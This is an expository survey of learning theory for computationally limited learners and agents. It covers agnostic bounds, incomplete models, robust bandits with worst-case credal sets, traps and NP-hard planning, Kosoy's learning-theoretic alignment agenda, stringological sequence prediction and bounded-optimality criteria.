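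We can also reduce one of the first two kinds of slowness by increasing the other. If we keep only widely spaced days and renumber them, as in Garrabrant's theorem about exponential-time traders, prices become accurate in fewer days, but each day takes more computation. A convergence rate in days therefore means little without a running time per day. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the two and leave measuring it as an open problem. Renumbering the days can't produce a computable waiting time for all sentences, because Alex's argument also applies to the new sequence of prices.

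Kosoy's defence of asymptotic results works best against the first complaint, that logical induction is slow to compute. She expected efficient analogues to exist for some large natural class of problems, and compared the situation to learning theory, which came before practical methods whose success it still can't fully explain. Such an analogue might well be faster to compute. Rob's complaint is about slow convergence. The mistake bound answers part of it, but that bound comes from the construction and its weights, so two markets can both satisfy the logical induction criterion and differ enormously in how many mistakes they make before converging.

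## What can a learner guarantee when the truth is too complex for its models?

Bayesian guarantees are strongest in the realizable case, where the true source of the data is one of the learner's hypotheses. Limited computing power usually rules this case out, because a Bayesian mixture has to run every hypothesis. A learner that can run a billion steps per prediction and keeps a thousand hypotheses can use at most a million steps on each. If it is predicting the weather, and simulating the weather takes more steps than that, none of its hypotheses is true and the problem is nonrealizable.

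The problem is harder when the environment contains other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) considers two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. Bob wants to do well against every strategy in H. Doing so generally takes more computation than any strategy in H uses, so Bob's strategy lies outside H and none of Alice's hypotheses describes it. Giving both players faster computers doesn't help, because as Alice's hypotheses become more complex, so does Bob's strategy. Finding a natural, general class that contains its own learner is called the grain of truth problem. It remains open, despite some progress with reflective oracles like the one in Appel's market.

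### Competing with the best hypothesis on the list

The usual response is to drop the assumption that any hypothesis is true and require only that the learner do almost as well as the best one. Such guarantees are called agnostic. Suppose a learner has N hypotheses and incurs a loss between 0 and 1 in each of T rounds. If it uses the algorithm that Voitovych and colleagues use to choose among candidate rules, its expected total loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most √(T·ln(N)/2), whatever the data. For 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 186.

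But the best hypothesis may itself be poor. Let d be its average excess loss per round over a forecaster who knows the true source, which serves as the distance from the truth to the nearest hypothesis. The learner's regret relative to that forecaster is then at most

√(T·ln(N)/2) + d·T.

With d = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the second term adds 100 units of loss. After a million rounds, the first term has grown to about 1,860 and the second to 10,000. The average regret therefore approaches 0.01 per round instead of zero, and only a better list of hypotheses can lower that limit.

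This algorithm is efficient if the list has polynomially many hypotheses and each runs in polynomial time. Larger classes are often a problem, even when their structure is simple. For example, a threshold rule answers "yes" when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. If some threshold rule fits all the examples, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. But if the best rule makes a few mistakes, finding one nearly as good seems to be infeasible in general. Kosoy and Pathak cite several such results, and point out that agnostic guarantees are even harder to get for learners that have to act. When a learner sees only the reward of the policy it tried, its regret can grow with the square root of the number of policies. With a million policies and a million rounds, √(10^6 × 10^6) is a million, which is no better than losing every round.

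### A pattern that the total loss hides

Suppose a source prints every bit twice, as in 00 11 11 00. The first bit of each pair can be anything, and may come from a process too complex for any of the learner's models to simulate. The second bit is easy to predict because it repeats the first, and we want any sensible learner to notice this.

An agnostic guarantee doesn't ensure that a learner will use a pattern that one of its hypotheses captures. For example, suppose a Bayesian gives equal weight to two hypotheses about pairs of bits in which the second bit always matches the first. Hypothesis A treats the first bit as a coin flip and is certain that the second will match it. Hypothesis B happens to give the correct first bit a probability of 99%, but gives a match only 60%. On each pair, A has a log loss of 1 bit and B has a log loss of about 0.01 + 0.74 = 0.75 bits. After 100 pairs, the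 odds are about 30 million to 1 in favour of B, and the mixture gives a match a probability of about 60% from then on.

The mixture satisfies its loss bound throughout. But each hypothesis has to predict every bit, and the mixture weights it only by its total loss. A predicts half of the bits perfectly, but the mixture does not give it a separate weight for those bits.

Even Solomonoff's predictor, which has unlimited time, faces a version of this problem. If the first bits are uncomputable, no program prints the whole sequence, so the usual theorem doesn't apply. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, showed that a normalised version of the predictor still learns the second bits. More generally, if a computable rule determines some of the bits from the bits before them, the probability of the correct bit tends to 1 at those positions, even if the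 rest of the sequence has no structure.

Some programs stop printing, so the original predictor's probabilities for "next bit 0" and "next bit 1" can add up to less than 1. The normalised version rescales them to add up to 1. Without this rescaling, the predictor can fail on very simple rules, because too much of its weight can stay on programs that print nothing more. Neither version is computable, so the theorem shows what ideal induction can do with partial patterns but doesn't provide an algorithm.

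### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy's paper on forecasting with incomplete models builds this ability into the hypotheses. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. The model is true if the real source is in the set. For the doubled bits, the set contains every distribution under which the second bit of each pair matches the first. The first bits can be coin flips, the output of a huge simulation, or the choices of an adversary who sees each forecast before picking the next bit.

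A model can also restrict probabilities without fixing them. Kosoy's example is a sensor with three possible readings that shows a random reading instead of the real one 30% of the time. Whatever the sensor is measuring, each reading has a probability of at least 10%. The incomplete model consists of all the distributions in which every reading has at least this probability.

Her main theorem states that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every true model on the list. In the example of A and B, one incomplete model could cover only the second bits, and another could give the correct first bit a probability of at least 99%. Both are true, so the forecasts converge to both, and B's success on the first bits no longer keeps the forecaster from learning the pattern in the second bits.

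Convergence here gives less weight to the distant future. With one natural choice of distance, a disagreement that first appears m bits after the next one counts for only 2^(−m). For the doubled bits, the probability of a match tends to 1 both for the next pair and for the pair 100 ahead. But the forecaster never has to be confident that all of the infinitely many future pairs will match. Kosoy's form of convergence is therefore weaker than the one in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem for Bayesians, which covers the whole future at once.

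The proof uses the market construction from logical induction, with one gambler for each model and each tolerance, such as 1/10 or 1/100. The gambler does not bet while the forecast is within the tolerance of the model. When the forecast is farther away, it lies outside the model, which is a convex set, so a standard theorem of geometry gives a flat surface that separates the forecast from the model. This surface corresponds to a bet whose average payoff is higher under every distribution in the model than under the forecast.

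For example, if the forecast gives a match a probability of 90%, the gambler pays 90 cents for a share that is certain to be worth $1. With the noisy sensor, she may pay 4 cents for a share worth at least 10 cents on average. She can lose many bets of the second kind in a row, so she makes a new bet only when her earlier ones are nearly settled. Kosoy shows that if the model is true, the gambler's debts then stay bounded with probability 1. If she kept making substantial bets, her winnings would grow without limit, which the market's prices prevent. Her bets must therefore shrink towards zero, which happens only if the forecast comes within her tolerance of the model.

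The theorem provides no efficient algorithm, convergence rate or limit on the amount of data needed, although the market's bound on each gambler's winnings still applies. The existence proof relies on a fixed-point theorem and on theorems about choosing measurable functions, which don't provide a way to compute the forecasts. Kosoy leaves computational complexity aside, except to note that a forecaster always takes more time than any of its models. The environment would therefore have to be simpler than the forecaster if the models were complete, but with incomplete models it can be far more complex, as long as it has some simple features.

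Rates are available in a simpler setting. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), a hypothesis gives a set of allowed labels for each case, and the learner also predicts a set. The prediction is correct if it includes the label that occurs and the true hypothesis allows every label in it. For the doubled bits, {0, 1} is the right prediction for the first bit of a pair, but a mistake for the second.

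Kosoy shows that, for every class of hypotheses, the lowest achievable number of mistakes in T rounds is constant, proportional to √T, or equal to T, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 rounds, the last two are about 100 and 10,000. She relates the setting to "apple tasting", where a learner finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it. Feedback is similarly incomplete here, because a learner that includes a forbidden label can't tell it has made a mistake if a different label occurs. The result doesn't limit the learner's computing time.

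### Judging decisions by the worst case

Ellsberg's paradox suggests a way for a learner to choose between options when its model leaves part of the outcome open. Urn I holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn II holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People usually value a $100 bet on red from urn I more than the same bet from urn II, and likewise for black. No single probability of red in urn II can explain this, because under any such probability the bets on red and black from urn II would be worth $100 together, the same as the two bets from urn I.

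A set of probabilities can explain it. Suppose the chance of red in urn II may be anything from 40% to 60%, and value each bet by its expected payoff in the worst case. Then each bet on urn II is worth $40, and each bet on urn I is worth $50. (Tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on raises the worst case for urn II to $50.) Decision theorists call such a closed convex set of distributions a credal set. Kosoy and Appel's theory of infra-Bayesianism uses credal sets in place of a single prior.

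*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies the worst-case rule to learning by trial and error. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an option, called an arm, and receives a reward. In Kosoy's version, which later papers call robust bandits, each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to each arm x. In each round, the learner picks an arm x, then an adversary picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's set for x, and the outcome y is drawn from that distribution. The learner sees y and gets the reward r(x, y).

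The value of an arm is its lowest expected reward over all distributions in h(x). Let V* be the value of the best arm under the true hypothesis. The regret after T rounds is

T·V* − (the learner's expected total reward).

The comparison is therefore with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do.

In one of Kosoy's examples, a city must set the timing of its traffic lights. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant but unknown, while the split between the two destinations depends on the weather, the films and even the lights. A separate road also has constant but unknown traffic. A hypothesis consists of the two constants, and the adversary controls the split. Drivers may change their behaviour abruptly when a red light gets slightly longer, so methods that need the reward to vary smoothly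 with the timing don't apply. Kosoy's theorem still guarantees regret of about √T, compared with the best timing for the worst possible split.

If the environment fits one of these incomplete hypotheses, the d·T term disappears, however complex the environment is, but the standard of success is also lower. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the true hypothesis allows the other arm's average reward to be anything between 0.4 and 1. The benchmark V* is then 0.5. If the second arm gives a reward of 1 every time, a learner who never tries it has no regret but misses 5,000 units of reward over 10,000 rounds. An agnostic learner that competes with the best fixed arm would have gained most of that reward.

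The size of the credal sets involves a similar trade-off. Larger sets are more likely to contain the real environment, but they also lower the reward that the theorem guarantees, because their worst case is worse. If no hypothesis on the list is true, even as an incomplete model, the bound doesn't apply.

### How much data is enough

Regret of order √T isn't possible for every class of credal sets. Kosoy proves it under four assumptions:

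- Each credal set restricts only the average outcome. Any distribution with an allowed average is allowed.
- The restrictions are linear equations, such as "trips to the beach plus trips to the cinema equal 0.6 on average".
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too fast.
- A finite list of unknown numbers describes the hypothesis, and these numbers enter the equations linearly.

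The second assumption excludes hypotheses such as "this arm pays at least 0.3 on average", and Kosoy notes that simple problems with inequalities of this kind often have poor regret bounds. The first assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because we can define the outcome to include the square or cube of the reward, and an equation can then restrict the averages of those powers too.

Up to logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with T, the regret is at most a constant times

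(R/S)·D^2·W^(5/6)·√T.

D is the number of unknown parameters, W is the number of independent equations, and R measures the size of the parameters. The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound and can be infinite. In some problems with a clear gap between the best arm and the rest, the regret grows only like log T.

S measures how steeply the equations cut through the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and the equation restricts the average to a horizontal line. If the line passes through the centre, moving it up by 0.01 barely shortens the allowed segment. At height 0.99, the segment extends 0.14 to each side, but moving the line up by 0.01 shrinks it to a single point. When a line nearly touches the edge, small errors in the learned equation therefore cause large errors in the worst case. S is 1 for the line through the centre and about 0.14 for the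 line near the edge, so the bound is about seven times larger for the line near the edge.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses consistent with the data so far. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome is precise enough to shrink the set substantially. The learner does well if this hypothesis is right and otherwise finds out that it is wrong. The theorem bounds only the amount of data. Kosoy gives no efficient way to find the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward, and says the computational complexity should be studied too.

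*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a broader class of decision problems, including linear robust bandits and reinforcement learning with a finite set of states, where actions also affect which situation the learner faces next. Its bounds also limit the amount of data the learner needs but don't address computational efficiency.

### A case that runs in polynomial time

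Kosoy and Pathak's October 2026 paper gives the first polynomial-time algorithm in this line of work, for a special case of the 2024 setting. Arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear in both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. As before, none of the equations may cut the outcome ball too close to its edge.

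Running in polynomial time is too weak a requirement by itself. A learner that needs 2^k steps to solve a problem with a k-bit description can play arbitrary arms for the first 2^k rounds. By then, 2^k steps is only linear in the number of rounds, so the learner can solve the problem within the time limit, and its average regret still tends to zero. Kosoy and Pathak therefore also require the regret to be at most a polynomial in k times T^(1−α), for some fixed α > 0. The delaying learner doesn't meet this bound because its regret can grow in proportion to T for the first 2^k rounds.

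The first algorithm works in blocks of n rounds. It keeps an ellipsoid containing the combinations of arms and average outcomes that it currently treats as possible. If some arm has no possible outcome in the ellipsoid, it picks that arm. Otherwise it picks the arm with the best worst case over the outcomes in the ellipsoid. It plays the chosen arm n times and averages the results. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, it stretches the ellipsoid to include the average.

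Each stretch multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log n stretches. The learner can lose up to about n units of reward in a block that leads to a stretch. In any other block, the remaining error comes from noise of about 1/√n in the averages, so the learner loses about √n. With T/n blocks, the total regret is about n + T/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best block length is n = T^(2/3), which gives a regret of about T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds.

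The second algorithm reduces the regret to about √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds. It gives outcomes outside the ellipsoid a penalty that grows with their distance from it, whereas the first algorithm treats them as impossible. The learner also checks the average after every round and ends the block as soon as the evidence of a mismatch is strong enough. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is the best possible rate. Kosoy and Pathak report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement from their notes, and that AI models drafted the appendix proofs, which they revised over several rounds.

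Choosing the arm is the hardest step to compute, because the learner has to maximise over arms a quantity that is itself a minimum over outcomes. The inner minimum can be rewritten as a maximum using duality, a standard optimisation technique. This leaves a single maximisation with a quadratic objective and a fixed number of quadratic constraints, which a 2016 algorithm by Daniel Bienstock can solve to any accuracy in polynomial time.

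Small changes to the problem make it intractable, as Kosoy and Pathak show:

| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Efficient learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ball | ball | linear | yes, regret about √T |
| simplex with d + 1 corners | ball | linear | yes, regret about √(dT) |
| ball | simplex | linear | NP-hard |
| general polytope | ball | linear | NP-hard |
| ball | ball | with products of arm, outcome and hypothesis | NP-hard |

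A simplex is a triangle or its equivalent in other dimensions. The second row is easy because only the corners matter, which reduces the problem to one with finitely many arms.

The third row is the most troubling for applications, because the probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes form a simplex. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's doses each month, and the patient has or lacks each of three symptoms. Studies provide equations for two of the symptoms, but the third is unpredictable. The 2024 theorem gives a regret bound of about √T for this problem, but the new algorithm doesn't cover it. The problem may still be manageable in practice, because it has only eight possible outcomes and the hardness results concern families of problems whose dimension grows.

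In all three NP-hard cases, even a learner that already knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the arm with the best worst case unless P equals NP. A subroutine that found the best arm for any given hypothesis would remove this obstacle, but Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class of problems for which finding the best arm is easy and learning is still computationally hard.

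## What can a polynomial-time agent guarantee when it has to act?

Unlike in a bandit problem, where every round starts afresh, most decisions affect the situations an agent faces later. A move in chess, for example, changes the position. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), which updates a programme from 2018, seeks regret bounds for agents in this wider setting and algorithms that achieve them in feasible time. It is an agenda for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents in which one could prove that a particular design is aligned.

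Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which predicts with the Solomonoff prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable because its prior is. Limiting the running time of the programs in the prior typically gives an agent that is computable but still far too slow. AIXI is also optimal only on average over its prior. She wants a guarantee for each environment separately, because an agent acts in only one.

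### Small worlds

Polynomial time is enough when the world has few states. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the agent sees the current state and picks an action, and these two determine the reward and the probabilities for the next state. If the agent knows the process, it can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states. If it doesn't, it can learn. An algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010 has a regret of about

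D·S·√(A·T)

after T steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is the diameter, the longest expected time that an agent taking the best route needs to get from one state to another. With 10 states, 2 actions and a diameter of 5, the bound is about 71,000 after a million steps, or 0.07 per step.

The problem is the number of states, which is m^n in a world of n objects that can each be in m states. Thirty lamps that are each on or off have 2^30 states, about a billion. If each action switches one lamp, the diameter is 30, and the bound isn't useful until T reaches about 3 × 10^22. But someone who knew that the lamps were independent could learn what the switches do by trying each one once. An algorithm has to exploit this kind of structure to cope with a realistic world.

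Kosoy lists two other shortcomings of the priors for which efficient learning is possible. They usually don't favour simple hypotheses, and they exclude irreversible actions.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Kosoy uses the word "trap" for an irreversible transition to a worse situation. Suppose that in one environment action A leads to a reward of −1 at every later step and action B to a reward of +1, that in another environment the rewards are swapped, and that the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. If it picks A with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is 2pT in the first environment and 2(1 − p)T in the second. One of these is at least T, so no agent can have sublinear regret in both environments, however much computing power it has.

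A sequence predictor never has this problem because its forecasts don't affect the data. AIXI has no regret bound over the class of all computable environments, since that class includes pairs like this one. Assuming there are no traps is unrealistic. Physical hazards such as cliffs are one reason, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that other agents have memories, so an action towards them may be irreversible.

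One approach, which Kosoy calls the expanding safety envelope, assumes that the agent knows at least one safe action in every state it can reach by safe actions. Taking these actions may reveal that others are safe too, and the agent can then use those to explore further. The agent competes with the best policy that uses only actions whose safety it can discover this way. But with a rich prior, the agent can rarely be certain that an action is safe, and Kosoy expects optimality guarantees for agents that take small risks to be intractable.

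### Planning with several hypotheses is NP-hard

An agent with a prior can still choose the policy with the best average result, even if no regret bound applies. But Kosoy notes that once there are traps, even approximating this policy is NP-hard. It stays NP-hard when the prior contains only a small number of deterministic MDPs with few states each.

A game built from the satisfiability problem shows why. The game uses a formula made of clauses such as "x1 or not x2 or x5", all of which have to be true. Someone secretly picks one clause at random. The agent sets x1 to true or false, then x2, and so on. As soon as a choice makes the secret clause true, the agent moves to a state where it gets reward 1 forever. If it runs out of variables first, it moves to a state where it gets reward 0 forever. For each secret clause, the game is a deterministic MDP, with only 102 states if there are 100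 variables.

While the game lasts, the agent learns only that its choices so far have not made the clause true. Its plan is therefore a single assignment of truth values, and its chance of winning is the share of clauses that this assignment makes true. A plan that always wins exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Approximating the best plan is also hard. If every clause has three different variables, a random assignment makes 7/8 of the clauses true on average. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a share that exceeds 7/8 by a fixed margin, even for satisfiable formulas.

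The difficulty comes entirely from the trap. If the agent could start over against the same secret clause, it would win within two attempts by setting every variable to true and, if that failed, setting every variable to false.

Kosoy suggests looking for approximation algorithms and measuring them by the fraction of the possible improvement over some baseline policy that they achieve. In the game, it is easy to find a baseline that makes at least 7/8 of the clauses true, so a planner that always achieved even 1% of the possible improvement would contradict Håstad's theorem. A useful guarantee would therefore have to be restricted to special priors or become weaker as problems grow.

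### Passwords

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives a simple example showing that, even without traps, no agent can guarantee a regret bound that is polynomial in the environment's description length and diameter and grows more slowly than T. Such a bound would be the counterpart of Solomonoff's bound for an agent that acts.

The agent types a 20-bit password, one bit per step. After a correct entry it reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it stays there. After a wrong entry it starts again, and all other states give no reward. Describing this environment takes about 20 bits, plus a fixed amount for the rules, and an agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in fewer than 40 steps. But there are 1,048,576 possible passwords, so an agent that doesn't know the correct one needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or more than ten million steps.

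After ten million steps, the expected regret is about 7.6 million. A bound such as 20 × 40 × √T would allow only about 2.5 million. A bound with larger exponents could allow the regret in this case, but each extra bit doubles the number of attempts, while any bound of the hoped-for form eventually grows by less than a factor of two with each bit.

Each bit of a pseudorandom generator's output rules out about half of the remaining seeds, but a failed login rules out only one password. The obstacle to finding the password is therefore a lack of information, which an agent with unlimited computing time also faces.

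Kosoy proposes treating the password as chance rather than as something to be learned. In algorithmic statistics, an environment can be described by a program together with its input. The environment's sophistication is the length of the shortest program that appears in a nearly shortest description of this kind. Here the program contains the rules of the game and the input is the password. Kosoy hopes for a regret bound that is polynomial in the sophistication and exponential only in the length of the random input. She has not proved such a bound, and it would still allow enormous regret for a long password, as any correct bound must.

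### A prior rich enough for the world

Kosoy's name for what she is looking for is a frugal universal prior. It should have four properties:

- It gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.
- It contains models sophisticated enough for the real world.
- For each hypothesis, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the lengths of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
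- If there are no traps, an efficient algorithm can learn which hypothesis is true with a good regret bound.

The Solomonoff prior has the first two properties, and a prior over small MDPs can have the last two. Restricting the Solomonoff prior to fast programs is not enough to give it the third property, because a process that is quick to simulate can still be hard to plan for. For example, if the agent sees only part of the state, finding a nearly optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

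Kosoy therefore wants to replace programs with a more restricted language for building large models out of small ones. One candidate, compositional polytope-MDPs, has two operations, combining parts that don't interact and stacking processes that run on different timescales. When parts are combined, the length of the description grows with the sum of their sizes, while the number of states grows with their product. The optimal policy can be computed in time polynomial in the length of the description, which gives the third property. In 2023, regret bounds for learning in this language were still future work. Requiring that combined parts not interact also excludes most of what makes the world complicated.

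Another candidate is string machines, which are automata built from the diagrams that category theorists use to show how processes connect. The full language of string machines can express any Turing machine, so the task is to restrict it by the right amount. In a later article, Ali Cataltepe added a way to account for running time. Kosoy also thinks it plausible that deep learning already learns efficiently with something like a frugal universal prior. She gives the theory of deep learning lower priority because many others work on it and a breakthrough could make AI systems much more capable.

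In a later comment on the agenda, looking ahead to 2025, she wrote that the search for such a language was "still very much open". In 2026 she and Pathak published a polynomial-time algorithm for robust bandits, which covers a learner that acts, but only when each round starts afresh.

### Predicting sequences built from copies

Kosoy's three 2026 papers on what she calls stringological sequence prediction come close to the frugal ideal, but only for prediction. (Stringology is the study of algorithms on strings.) In *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy (2026) looks for prediction algorithms that are efficient, have provable mistake bounds, and become nearly perfect on rich classes of deterministic sequences. Solomonoff induction meets all of these requirements except efficiency. Some efficient methods for random processes fail the last requirement because the only deterministic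 sequences they learn are periodic.

She uses the smallest straight-line program, in which every rule joins strings that other rules produce, instead of the shortest program that prints a string. The Thue–Morse sequence, for example, starts with 0, and each step appends a copy of the string so far with 0s and 1s exchanged, giving 01, then 0110, then 01101001. The sequence never becomes periodic, but each doubling needs only two rules. If A is the string so far and B is A with 0s and 1s exchanged, the next pair is AB and BA. About 40 rules therefore generate the first million symbols.

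Kosoy's predictor makes at most a constant times m·log n mistakes on any string of n symbols that a straight-line program of size m can generate. For the first million symbols of Thue–Morse, m·log n is about 800. The predictor does not need the program as input. It uses LZ77, a compression method that replaces repeated passages with references to earlier copies, and stores about m·log n bits.

A simpler algorithm in the same paper shows how such a predictor can work. It divides the sequence into blocks of length 2, 4, 8 and so on, and stores each block it has seen in a dictionary, as a pair of shorter blocks. To predict the next symbol, it finds the dictionary entries that agree with the current unfinished blocks and takes a vote among them. In the Thue–Morse sequence, every block of four is 0110 or 1001, so the first symbol of a block determines the other three.

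Kosoy also proves which complexity measures allow few mistakes if computing time doesn't matter. Roughly, at most 2^m strings may have complexity m or less, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The length of the shortest fast program meets this condition. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor can have a matching mistake bound, because pseudorandom strings have short, fast programs. A tractable measure must assign these strings high complexity, and the size of the smallest straight-line program evidently does.

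The two later papers consider other kinds of repetition. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) describes a string by equations between regularly spaced positions. For example, fold a strip of paper in half many times in the same direction, unfold it, and write 1 or 0 for the direction of each crease, starting with 1101100. Number the positions from 0. Then three equations and two given symbols describe a sequence of any length:

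- Position 0 has a 1, and every fourth position after it repeats the symbol four places earlier.
- Position 2 has a 0, and every fourth position after it does the same.
- Position 2t + 1 has the same symbol as position t.

The string's arithmetic repetition complexity is the smallest number of equations and given symbols needed to specify it. If this number is m, Kosoy's polynomial-time predictor makes at most a constant times m·log n mistakes, but she found no useful bound on its memory. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) covers a narrower class, in which a program builds the string by interleaving shorter ones in regular layers. Its predictor runs in nearly linear time and uses very little memory on suitably structured sequences.

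| Complexity measure m | Mistakes | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| states of an automaton that reads the position in base k, in either direction | km | km |
| size of a straight-line program | m | m |
| arithmetic repetition complexity | m | no useful bound |
| width of a layered interleaving program | m | m |

The entries leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and the last row assumes a fixed list of allowed ways to interleave. Kosoy leaves open whether the more expressive measure must use more memory.

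These results fall far short of a guarantee for an agent that has to act. They apply to deterministic sequences, and noise weakens the bounds considerably. If random errors corrupt 1% of a million symbols, a straight-line program needs thousands of extra rules to record them, and the bound then allows at least tens of thousands of mistakes. A forecaster who knew the underlying pattern would make about 10,000. Kosoy plans to extend the approach to random processes and to learning from rewards.

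### Learning about computations by running them

Another part of the agenda concerns metacognitive agents, which can run any program and observe its output as well as act on the world. Such an agent can learn about computations as it learns about everything else. Kosoy's main motive is the problem of traps, which can make it unsafe for an agent to practise in the outside world. Running a program is usually harmless, so the agent can still practise on programs. If it survives long enough, it can learn most of the facts about computation that it needs to plan well.

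In the clause game, the agent could test assignments on a simulated copy before making its first real choice. Finding a good enough assignment is still NP-hard, and no known method does it in a polynomial number of tests. A guarantee would have to compare the agent with what it could have learned in the time available. Kosoy also mentions exceptions to the assumption that running programs is harmless, such as code that exploits a flaw in the agent's hardware.

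Kosoy gives four reasons why logical induction is not enough for such an agent. First, its guarantees are about beliefs, but an agent needs guarantees about achieving goals. Second, those guarantees lack useful convergence rates, partly because the inductor learns from a fixed stream of theorems instead of choosing which computations are worth running. Third, the theory does not address how much computation is required. Fourth, an inductor does not use what it has learned to improve how it learns.

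Kosoy points to research on learning automata for how an agent might choose computations well. A learner can identify an unknown automaton with polynomially many questions if it can ask what the automaton outputs on a given input and whether a proposed automaton is correct, with a counterexample if it isn't. A metacognitive agent can answer the first kind of question by running a program. For the second kind, it can keep predicting with its current proposal and treat each wrong prediction as a counterexample. The number of mistakes is then polynomial in the size of the automaton. Extending this from automata to planning is an open problem. In her later comment, Kosoy called metacognitive agents increasingly important but said that an in-depth analysis was still pending.

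### Comparing programs with other programs

All these proposals aim to bring an agent close to the best policy for its environment. Another approach is to compare the agent only with other programs that run on the same machine, as the theory of optimal estimators does for predictions. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) calls a program bounded-optimal if no other program for its machine does better on average in a given class of environments. Such a program exists whenever the machine can hold only finitely many programs, but finding it is usually infeasible.

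Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, for some constant k, the program on a machine k times faster does at least as well as every rival on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. The constant makes it possible to build good agents out of good parts. Suppose an agent faces an unknown deadline and has a good program for every known deadline. It can run the programs for deadlines of 1 second, 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on, one after another. Whenever the deadline comes, the last completed run had more than a quarter of the total time, so a machine four times faster makes up for not knowing the deadline.

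Traps and passwords don't undermine this definition, because every rival agent faces them too. But optimality is relative to the designer's class of environments, and it doesn't imply that the agent learns anything about the environment it is in.

*Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives* (Orton, 2023) explains why general theories of this kind rarely specify what the best program does. If a game requires the player to factor large integers, for example, a theory that described optimal play under a time limit would also have to settle how fast factoring can be, which complexity theorists have failed to do for decades. Work on general models therefore tends to prove that good programs exist, while models that yield usable algorithms each cover one aspect of limited computation.

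Orton's thesis takes the narrower approach of studying specific models. In one, players memorise strong moves before a game but have limited memory, and Orton gives polynomial-time algorithms for finding the best response and an approximate equilibrium. In another, a learner faces a stream of problems and can run B different solvers on each, and Orton shows how the regret guarantee gets stronger as B increases. In a third, an agent gradually accumulates knowledge and solves subproblems as they become tractable.

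*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a general criterion that takes modest computation to satisfy. In each round, the agent chooses one of several options and states the reward it expects, between 0 and 1. Each efficiently computable hypothesis supplies a recommended option and a promised reward. The criterion requires that the agent's stated expectations not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. It also requires that if a hypothesis's promised reward exceeds the agent's expectation in infinitely many rounds, the agent test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and that the total amount by which rewards fall short of the promised rewards in those tests grow without limit.

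An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis receives a small allowance and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and keeps the reward, and the agent states the winning bid as its expectation. Suppose the allowances total 1,000 after a million rounds. Since no hypothesis can go into debt, the winning bids exceed the rewards by at most 1,000 in total, or 0.001 per round. A hypothesis that keeps promising more than the winning bid must be short of money, because otherwise it would bid what it promises and win. Its total allowance grows without limit, so it can stay short of money forever only if its losses on the rounds it wins also grow without limit.

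The auction avoids the fixed-point searches and satisfiability tests that make logical induction so slow. Only a slowly growing number of hypotheses has to take part, so if each runs in t^2 steps in round t, the agent needs t^2 steps times a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. The agent does have to be slower than its hypotheses, just as a logical inductor has to be slower than its traders. Otherwise, if the option that the agent doesn't choose always gives a reward of 1, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend the other option and predict that reward, and the agent would never test it.

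The criterion also gives sensible results where ordinary regret bounds fail. Suppose one option gives a certain reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if a predictor has correctly calculated that the agent won't take it, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent always has regret, because whichever option it takes, the other would have given more. But if a hypothesis recommends the certain option and promises a reward of 0.5, the agent always receives that reward when it follows the recommendation. The agent must therefore average at least 0.5 in the long run, which it can do only by taking the certain option in nearly every round.

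In this theory, the value of a choice is its immediate reward, so the theory doesn't cover plans whose rewards come later. It also assumes that the agent can recover from mistakes. If a hypothesis predicts a high reward for an irreversible action, the agent can test this prediction only by taking that action.
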